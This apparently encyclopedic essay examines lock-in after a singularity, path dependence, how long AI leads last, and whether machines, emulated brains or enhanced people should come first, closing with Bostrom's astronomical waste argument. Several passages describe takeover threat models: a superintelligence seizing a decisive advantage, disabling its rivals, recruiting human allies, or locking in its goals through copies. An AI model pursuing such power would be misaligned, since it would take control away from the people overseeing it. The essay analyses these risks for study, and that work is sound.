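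Exponential growth can also produce a huge gap if it is fast enough. A project with a three-month lead is 19% more capable than its follower if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times more capable if it doubles every week. KatjaGrace reports that the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that length could be decisive in a transition lasting weeks, but probably not in one lasting decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a slow transition also gives developers time to license copies and competitors time to build alternatives.

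In a guest note to KatjaGrace's summary, Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread. A technology is worth more when more people use it, so a small group normally sells or leases its invention instead of hoarding it. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter replied that a project need not outproduce everybody, because controlling enough armies or stealing faster than the world economy grows would be enough. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with robbing the world.

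Christiano's figure depends on the project's budget. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold jump in productivity. So as projects grow, the objection depends less on productivity and more on whether governments would let one company keep such a lead.

The commenters also looked for historical examples of decisive advantages. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. But European diseases killed many of their opponents, and large numbers of local rebels fought on their side. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies in much the same way. These conquests show that a small force can defeat a far larger one, but not how much of the victory came from better technology.

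A leader may also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. It proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The American monopoly may never have been decisive, since the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry to Germany. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage. Most governments would refuse an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but a machine that cared only about how much it could gain might accept.

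Even a singleton would leave much about the future undecided. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a machine that enforces a few background rules as singletons. All of them could solve problems that a divided world cannot, such as arms races. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. But a singleton that enforced only a ban on war might allow its inhabitants to live in thousands of different ways. The strong form requires a singleton that also has particular goals and keeps them.

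### How goals could outlast their makers

Every regime so far has depended on people who die, children who disagree with their parents, and officials who interpret orders in their own way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these limits. They start from the fact that engineers can copy digital information exactly and repair it when it decays.

Suppose an institution stores each bit of its goals on three separate machines and corrects any disagreement by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of flipping between checks, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Extra copies are cheap, so the institution can make an error as unlikely as it wishes, as long as no single fire or hacker can damage most of the copies at once.

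Preserving a goal is useless unless something continues to act on it. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution forever. It would take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts that AGI in charge of the military and police machines, or designs those machines to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
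4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that newer systems still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution. This kind of lock-in does not require a single world power, because two countries could use a similar method to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's machines.

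Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This is a claim about what is technically possible, and it does not imply that those powers would agree. They also assume that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. If the engineers get the goals wrong, error correction will preserve the wrong goals just as reliably.

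Even if the original AGI is reloaded exactly, one trained in 2035 might not understand the world of 2535. If it rejected everything unfamiliar, the institution could not adapt to new threats, but if it accepted the newer systems' explanations, they might gradually lead it away from what its makers meant. Exact copying therefore prevents decay but leaves much of the problem of interpretation unsolved.

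Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because digital societies might remain stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody has yet run an institution of the kind it describes for a year, so the argument still rests on reasoning about its components.

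### Entrenchment by stages

A ruler could secure a million years of power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Permanent lock-in requires the danger of losing power to fall quickly enough from stage to stage. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, they have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, and they are certain to fall eventually. A smaller constant chance would only delay their fall. If the chance instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

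MacAskill gives several reasons why the danger might fall. Rulers could stop ageing or copy their minds. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Governments could design new digital citizens to approve of the regime, which would then have little need for secret police. And once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention could upset the existing order.

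Path dependence, meaning that early events continue to affect later ones, can also occur without a world government. MacAskill thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that nobody could capture one. Whoever claimed the stars first could then keep or sell them, and the original division would still affect who owned what a million years later. Several powers might then share the future, but a short period of settlement would largely fix their shares.

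A fast transition can create path dependence by accident. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but the people involved would have thought and negotiated at their usual speed. A government facing one such crisis after another might introduce mass surveillance as an emergency measure and never remove it. Speeding up the transition itself, rather than only starting it sooner, makes such mistakes more likely.

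MacAskill also suggests that the crucial event may already have happened. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and AGI institutions then enforced its liberal ideas, the people who wrote its constitution in 1787 would have influenced the far future. The first superintelligence would then carry forward a choice made long before.

### An urn with a memory

An early event can have lasting effects even without a ruler to enforce them, as in this example. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The colours could stand for two rival technologies, and each draw for a customer who copies some earlier customer's choice.

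Before the first draw, red's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the first ball is red, each share becomes likely in proportion to its size, so 80% is four times as likely as 20%. The chance that red ends with more than half is then 1 − (1/2)², or three in four. If the first three balls are red, that chance rises to 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15 in 16.

The urn therefore illustrates the weak form of the claim. A red first draw raises red's chance of ending with the larger share from one in two to three in four, but blue may still end up ahead, and people go on drawing both colours forever. Early draws also matter much more than late ones. A red draw raises red's expected final share from 50% to about 67% when the urn holds one ball of each colour, but only to about 50.5% when it holds fifty of each.

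A different rule gives a result much closer to the strong form. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of its balls. With two red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is then four in five instead of two in three. Eventually, every draw is the same colour. If the first draw is red, there is about a 54% chance that nobody will ever draw blue, compared with zero under the original rule.

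The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how ordinary choices can produce this result in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two technologies, A and B, become more useful as more people adopt them. Some customers naturally prefer A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose the customers who prefer B value it ten points more than A, and each earlier adopter adds two points to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than five adopters, these customers choose A as well, so everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow.

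A run of similar customers is certain to give one technology enough of a lead to lock it in eventually, but nobody can predict which one. The winner may be the worse technology. If A works well from the start while B would have become better after a thousand sales, the early customers all have reason to buy A, and B never gets the chance to improve.

Arthur's result holds only if returns keep increasing. If each technology stopped improving after three adopters, A could never gain more than six points on B. B's supporters would keep buying it, so both technologies would survive. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company that believes in B sells it at a loss until it improves. Whether the first route to a singularity locks out the others therefore depends on how long its early advantages keep growing and whether anyone is willing and able to fund the alternatives.

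### Keyboards and reactors

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), made the standard keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. The inventors of an early typewriter arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, so offices bought machines with it, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Later machines did not jam in the same way, but the layout stayed. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

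Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys*. They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training to regain their old speed. They then gained less from further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in the market and in public typing contests.

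Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted but disagree about whether anybody lost much by it. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished avoidable mistakes from choices that could be recognised as bad only later, and thought that only the avoidable mistakes counted against markets. For someone deciding whether to hasten a singularity, however, a permanent error that nobody could have recognised in time is as serious as an avoidable one.

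Robin Cowan (1990) studied a more expensive case in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. In the 1950s, engineers were considering reactors cooled by ordinary ("light") water, heavy water or gas, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a compact reactor was important. American manufacturers used that experience to build power stations, and government support and low introductory prices helped them sell the design abroad. Engineers learned more about light water from each new station, and the other designs came to look riskier.

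Cowan argued that light-water reactors may not have been the best choice for power stations. This is hard to test, because nobody built the other designs in comparable numbers. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada continued with heavy-water reactors and Britain with gas-cooled ones for decades. But an early buyer with special needs influenced everyone who came later, and the case resembles the choice between routes to a singularity in this one important way. If AI arrives first because it is commercially useful, people may never learn whether emulated brains would have been safer.

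The urn helps explain why such choices are difficult. A push has the most effect when the urn holds few balls, which is also when people know least about the colours. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, change has become expensive.

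These cases support the weak form of the claim but not the strong form, because neither the keyboard nor the light-water reactor could stop anyone from building an alternative. Computer users can now change their keyboard layout in seconds, although few do. A superintelligent singleton, however, could prevent people from trying anything else.

### Competition, selection and drift

The main objection to lock-in is that history has been full of change, so the effects of any one event should fade. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Past change does not prove that change will continue, especially if its causes, such as death and invention, are about to disappear. This reply is sound, but it shows only that the world could settle into a lasting state, not that the first superintelligence would choose that state.

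Competition has often corrected bad starts. Bostrom notes that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and reformers may copy a more successful neighbour. None of this can happen under a singleton, where there is only one power. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt permanent lock-in only if the world remains multipolar, with several comparable powers.

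Selection might also make it irrelevant who arrived first. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, but one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%. After a thousand years, the faster group has about 17,000 times as much. If this continued, whichever values favoured growth would dominate, regardless of who had arrived first. But limited space would eventually slow the faster group, and if defence were as easy as MacAskill suggests, the slower group could keep what it had. A singleton could also change the rules so that growth no longer brought power.

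Values may also drift because minds that keep learning may come to want different things. If they drift at random, the choice of first route matters for a time, but nobody can predict its effects far ahead. If selection instead leads to the same outcome whichever route comes first, the choice makes no lasting difference. In either case, the distant future would give no reason to prefer one route, and the argument about hastening would depend on nearer consequences.

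Competitors can also prevent lock-in by catching up quickly. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model might lead by only a month or two, because rivals would hire its staff and discover techniques that let them overtake it. He makes an exception for a leader that disables or destroys its competitors, the possibility that most concerns Bostrom. Another argument is that rivals would form coalitions against the frontrunner, a view that AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports but disputes.

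### How long AI leads last

Recent leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of capability, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how long each model ranked first. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

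Followers have also stayed fairly close. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson wrote in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

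These figures are strong evidence against the idea that one laboratory is already years ahead of everyone else. They reveal less about who controls the frontier, because the seven-week median applies to models, and a company that replaces its own leading model starts a new stay at the top. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the lead can change frequently among a few companies while remaining in one country.

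The figures also may not apply to a system that improves itself. They compare models that outsiders can test, but a laboratory could keep its best system private and use it for research. Laboratories that are behind have been able to study published methods, use a rival's models and recruit its staff. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would have reason to prevent this, and Anthropic has already withheld findings that could help other developers.

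The gap in capability can also grow while a follower stays the same number of months behind. If the pace of progress doubles, a four-month lag equals eight months of progress at the old pace. If the pace rises tenfold, the same lag equals more than three years. The leader could widen the gap further if its system was doing most of the research while its rivals still relied on people.

A seven-week lead would be of almost no use if AI progress stayed near its present pace, but it might be decisive if capability began to double every few days. The most useful warning would be a capability gap that widened while the lag in months stayed the same. Epoch's two estimates of this gap for open-weight models, 7 points and then 8, are too close together to show such a trend. They also exclude unreleased systems, where a decisive lead would probably begin.

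## Comparing routes: machines, emulated brains or enhanced people first

If the first technology to succeed can shift the odds for everything that follows, a foundation or government might try to choose which technology comes first. To choose well, it would need to know which route is safest in itself, what each route leads to next, and whether its preferred route could still come first.

### Changing the order of inventions

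The general strategy is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom (2002) proposed it in *Existential Risks* because he thought people could rarely, if ever, fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. His main example was a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild and could destroy the natural world. If somebody will probably build such a robot eventually, it is important to have a defence ready before many countries know how to build one.

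The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if all of them arrive eventually. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that vaccines could have been invented before long sea voyages, in which case European ships might not have brought such terrible epidemics to the Americas. He also describes substitute technologies, which make another technology unnecessary, as petroleum did with whale oil. People who favour developing emulated brains or enhanced humans first hope that these will make AI unnecessary, or at least provide better minds to build it later.

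Favouring a route is different from favouring speed, so someone can promote one route and still oppose haste. Suppose that AI would arrive in 20 years and emulation in 25. If governments double the pace of all research, the two arrive in 10 and 12½ years, and AI still comes first. If a foundation speeds up only emulation, so that it takes 18 years, the order changes but the singularity comes only two years earlier. If governments instead delay AI until year 26, emulation comes first and the singularity comes five years later.

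Bostrom's view of haste changed. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying robots and the defences against them. By 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his later book, he thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view. Better hardware brings AI sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It also gives a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to be careful.

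According to *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), the strategy requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, and gives low-emission energy as a model.

AI is a difficult case for the second requirement. Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons, which few armies seemed to want, but people still make recreational drugs despite decades of laws against them. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which makes control easier, but many companies and states want it badly and no single authority governs them all. Partly because of these limits, Sandberg would put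 more effort into speeding up the safer technologies.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has turned the idea into a broader programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains that a technology qualifies if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps them attack, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include open-source vaccines, clean indoor air and tools that let the public check claims on social media.

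Buterin defends these criteria by describing what happens when people drop one of them. Without the emphasis on defence, attackers keep the advantage, and the world either suffers a catastrophe or accepts a protector who never gives up power. If people build defences but put one authority in charge, that authority may become the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If people try to stop technological progress altogether, they lose its benefits, and anyone who cheats gets ahead.

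*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the programme works only if builders keep to the criteria and other people reward them for it, perhaps for centuries, even when it is more profitable not to. Buterin was most impressed by the objection that nobody can finish the defences in time if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He replied by supporting legal liability for harm caused by AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's computing power for a year or two.

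His criteria also affect the choice of route, because they treat ownership as part of safety. Even a perfect copy of a kind and sensible person would give one company a great deal of power if the copy could run only in that company's data centre.

### Artificial intelligence

On the AI route, engineers build a system that can do most intellectual work, including research on its successors. The argument for safety is that engineers choose what to build, so they could in principle design a machine that people can understand and test in stages, whereas natural selection did not make the brain easy to inspect. But companies train very large networks instead of designing each part, and they only partly understand the results.

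McAleese (2022) summarises the main objections in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and a pointless aim such as counting the digits of pi is much easier to specify than human flourishing. Almost any aim also gives a machine a reason to gather resources. Finally, a careful team has to make the machine both capable and safe, while a careless team only has to make it capable and may therefore finish sooner.

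McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 10% for the whole century, but assumed that people would work hard to reduce it. Both figures are personal judgements, and they differ enough to change which route looks best.

AI is much closer than any alternative. AI systems already do some of the research that goes into their successors, and no other route has comparable feedback yet.

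### Emulated brains

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the emulation route in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). It has three steps:

1. A laboratory preserves a brain, cuts it into extremely thin slices and photographs them.
2. Software turns the pictures into a map of the neurons and of the synapses that connect them.
3. A computer runs a model of the whole network.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) estimated that a model of the brain with simple neurons would need about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and one that followed the electrical activity inside each cell about 10²². Nobody knows yet how much detail would be enough.

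Emulated brains might be safer because people have long experience of human minds, and an accurate copy of a decent person should want roughly what that person wants. *Superintelligence 27* lists Bostrom's doubts about this. A copy might be accurate enough to do useful work but not to keep the original's values. Once somebody modifies it to think better, past experience of people is a poor guide to how it will behave. People with great power have also often behaved badly.

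Some writers hope that emulation would bring a slower transition, with more time to correct mistakes, but the transition could be sudden. If computers are already cheap when scientists solve the last biological problem, there will be an overhang of unused hardware, on which the first successful emulation could immediately run in thousands of copies.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson explored what would follow if emulated brains came first. An employer could run as many copies of one excellent engineer as its computers could support. Competition among copies would push wages down to about the cost of the hardware, and the economy might double every month or so. Hanson suggested that typical emulations might think a thousand times faster than people, and that their era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. To the emulations, that would feel like a thousand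 years or more, but ordinary people and their governments would have hardly any time to respond.

Brain emulation is still at an early stage. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. A summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a shortage of experimental data as the main barrier, rather than computers or algorithms. Mapping one neuron's connections cost about $16,000 in 1986, and the price could approach $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

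AI could greatly reduce the cost of mapping a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to check the map that software draws from them. If software could do the checking too, nearly all of the expense would disappear. A newer method swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this method could scan a human brain for perhaps $4 billion, compared with about $100 billion using electron microscopes.

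Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists have had a complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, for nearly forty years, and they still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a much larger model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which researchers ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They can use it to study how diseases such as epilepsy spread, but a human brain has about nine thousand times as many neurons.

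Learning is the hardest part to reproduce. As the LessWrong post explains, most simulations keep the strength of every synapse fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory. To find the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, scientists would have to observe synapses in a living brain, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might still talk sensibly while its moods and personality slowly changed, as a person's might after years on a drug. This is a serious problem for the safety case, which depends on the copy keeping the original's values.

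### Enhanced people

Biologists might instead raise human intelligence directly. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much choosing among embryos could raise a child's IQ. They assumed that the part of IQ that a genetic test could predict has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. The expected gain is 7.5 points times the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo in a batch usually exceeds the average.

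| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo's expected lead, in standard deviations | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of a hundred embryos instead of the best of ten adds only about seven IQ points. Larger gains would require repeated selection, which nobody can yet do with human cells. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's cells, combine them to make new embryos and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ten such rounds, each picking the best of ten, might add as many as 130 points.

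The table also assumes a perfect test. If a test captures only a quarter of the variation it is meant to predict, the gain falls by half. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that parents could expect a gain of only about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. Tests have improved since, and by 2025 some American companies were selling embryo screening that included a prediction of intelligence.

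Enhanced people would grow up in families and live under the same laws as everyone else, and their numbers would rise slowly. Bostrom gave a different reason in 2002 for pursuing intelligence enhancement as vigorously as possible. He thought it could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and so help against many kinds of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more urgent reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe present researchers cannot make superintelligence safe, so they want the world to stop building it and make some people much smarter, in the hope that those people could solve the problem.

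Enhancing people first is risky because cleverer people would also be better at building AI, and some of them might be reckless. Nielsen (2024) makes a related point in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that brain implants and other enhancements might help people resist a hostile AI, but would also give dangerous people new abilities.

Selection is also slow. A child whose parents chose an embryo in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053. Brain–computer interfaces could help adults sooner, and Buterin hopes that ever closer links between people and AI tools will eventually produce a superintelligence that is partly human. But by September 2025 Neuralink had put its implants into only twelve people, all with severe paralysis. The implants let them control computers by thought, which restores an ability they had lost but does not make them more intelligent.

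### A second transition

Bostrom saw two complications in the case for emulation. The first is that emulation would probably not replace AI. Emulated engineers would have the same reasons to build AI as living engineers, and would work faster. The world would then go through two transitions, first to emulation and then to AI, each with its own risk.

An AI transition that came after brain emulation might be safer than one today. New AI systems would enter a world that already moved quickly, so they would have less of an advantage. Their supervisors would also be closer to them in speed, and perhaps in ability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that people will eventually be unable to keep up with AI, even if it improves gradually, and will have to hand control to faster emulated humans, trusted AI systems or both.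 Finally, the group that developed emulation might have a long lead, which would let it take its time over AI but also make it easier for the group to seize power.

Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of the two together is unclear.

### The leak into brain-like AI

The other complication is that emulation research may help people to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this argument most fully:

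1. An emulation requires many separate discoveries, and some are far harder than others.
2. Researchers will therefore learn to imitate parts of the brain long before they can imitate all of it.
3. If those parts help to explain human intelligence, AI developers will want them, and a project large enough to finish the job is unlikely to keep them secret.
4. The developers will then have more capable AI, without the human values that made emulation attractive.

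On this account, a complete success would be very good, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be harmful, and most research programmes would end up in that range. Teams may also use machine learning to fill in what they do not understand. For example, if scientists cannot discover how neurons change overnight, they might train a network to do something that works equally well. The result might resemble a person for half a minute, then drift away from human behaviour as it learned in an inhuman way.

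The danger may be smaller for research that only maps the brain's wiring, because a map does not reveal how the brain learns. The LessWrong post also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. This estimate is rough. It comes from an appendix that its author describes as mostly written by Claude, and would be far too low if the brain uses a method that AI developers badly need.

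The two arguments apply to different futures. If present AI methods keep working, AI will probably arrive long before emulation, and developers will have little need for findings about the brain. If those methods stall, emulation has more time and its best chance of coming first, but the leak is also most dangerous then, because a discovery about how brains learn could be exactly what AI developers lack.

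### A numerical comparison

The complications can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe if it comes first, so the chance of survival is 70%. Suppose also that emulation carries a 10% risk and the AI that follows it carries 20%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so emulation first looks slightly better.

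Suppose there is a 30% chance that the research yields brain-like AI instead, which carries a 40% risk. The chance of survival becomes 0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 60%, or 68.4%, so AI first is better. The two options are equal when the chance of getting brain-like AI is one in six.

The result depends even more on how much emulation reduces the later risk from AI, as the next table shows. The chance of survival if AI comes first is 70% throughout.

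| Risk from AI after emulation | Survival with no leak | Survival with a 30% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 74.7% |
| 15% | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| 20% | 72% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 63% | 62.1% |

In the last row, emulation doesn't make AI any safer and only adds a danger. Its own risk of 10% is worth taking only if it lowers the later risk from 30% to below about 22%. Someone who supports emulation because human minds are safer than machines must therefore also explain why emulated people would handle AI better than living people can. The exception is if emulated people never build AI, but somebody would have to enforce that permanently.

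A real programme might also produce neither a success nor a leak before AI arrives in the usual way. With the original figures, a success raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and a leak lowers it by 10, so promoting emulation helps only if a success is more than five times as likely as a leak. If emulation would cut the later risk to 15%, a success raises the chance of survival by 6.5 points and needs to be only about one and a half times as likely as a leak.

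Bostrom's own conditions fit this arithmetic. Promoting emulation is the better choice for someone who believes most of the following:

- Living people are unlikely to learn to control AI in time, so help from emulated researchers would be valuable.
- A leak is unlikely, or would do little harm because AI developers already know what the brain could teach them.
- The second transition would be fairly safe.
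- A world with several competing powers would be acceptable, since a slower transition makes one more likely.
- Emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time, so a modest push could change the order.
- Superintelligence should arrive neither very early nor very late.

### Whether a slower route can still come first

The timing condition is now the hardest to meet. The LessWrong post predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and considers it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a whole human brain by then. Spending on the scale of AI investment might change this, but emulation probably gets only the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

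AGI would speed up emulation, but laboratories would still have to grow neurons, treat tissue with chemicals and test the method on mice. The post estimates that this would take at least about six months, even if everything worked the first time, and probably more than a year. The first emulations would also be expensive. Each might need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run at human speed, mainly because of the memory needed to store its synapses. If the world had the equivalent of 100 million such chips at the end of 2027, as the post projects, 1% of them could run about 50 emulated people.

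Emulation might still arrive after AGI but before superintelligence. AI systems could check the brain maps and help model the neurons, and the emulated people could then help supervise the next generation of AI. For this to happen, AI developers would have to hold back their systems for a year or more while others scanned brains. Embryo selection would need a delay of decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a long halt. Funding scanners or genetics is therefore unlikely to change which route comes first unless somebody also slows AI.

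Differential technological development remains possible even if AI is certain to come first, because many smaller inventions have yet to be made. A government can still fund vaccines, secure software and research on controlling AI, and try to have them ready before the most dangerous systems are built. Most of this work would also be useful if emulation or enhancement came first.

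## Moral arguments: speed against safety

Even someone who knew how dangerous each route was would have to decide how much danger an earlier singularity is worth. Much of the disagreement is about whose losses count.

### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for putting safety first begins as an argument for haste. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy, and that an advanced civilisation could support people with it. His reasoning has seven steps:

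1. An advanced civilisation could spread through the nearby universe and support an enormous number of people.
2. Their lives would be worth living, and each such life adds value however many others there are.
3. A good life has the same value whenever somebody lives it.
4. Each year of delay therefore loses all the good lives that people could have lived in that year.
5. An existential catastrophe loses the good lives of every later year as well.
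6. People can realistically change the date by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years.
7. So even a slight change in the chance of getting there outweighs any realistic change in the date.

Bostrom estimated the loss in step 4 for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a human mind, he also made an estimate with ten billion biological people around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives for every second of delay.

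Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. His argument therefore favors safety over speed, although its earlier steps alone would imply that bringing settlement forward by one second does more good than almost anything else a person could do.

A simple calculation gives the same result. Suppose a delay raises the chance of reaching a good future from 80% to 81%, every good year is equally valuable, and the end date is fixed. The longest delay worth accepting then depends on how long the good future would last.

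| Length of the good future | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | about 12 years |
| 1 million years | about 12,000 years |
| 1 billion years | about 12 million years |

The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Someone who finds Bostrom's figures for stars and computers absurd can therefore still accept his conclusion. With a billion years at stake, a twenty-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one chance in sixty million.

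Step 3 matters much more to the result. If a good life counts for 1% less for each year before it is lived, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about fifteen months, however long the future is. A yearly chance of catastrophe during the wait has the same effect. The argument also leaves open whether waiting would reduce the risk at all, and on Bostrom's premises a delay that doesn't reduce it is a pure loss.

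Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by settling space late, a loss he thought people should accept for the sake of safety. As the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, many later writers use the phrase for the value lost by never settling space, or by settling it badly.

### Changing the future or reaching it sooner

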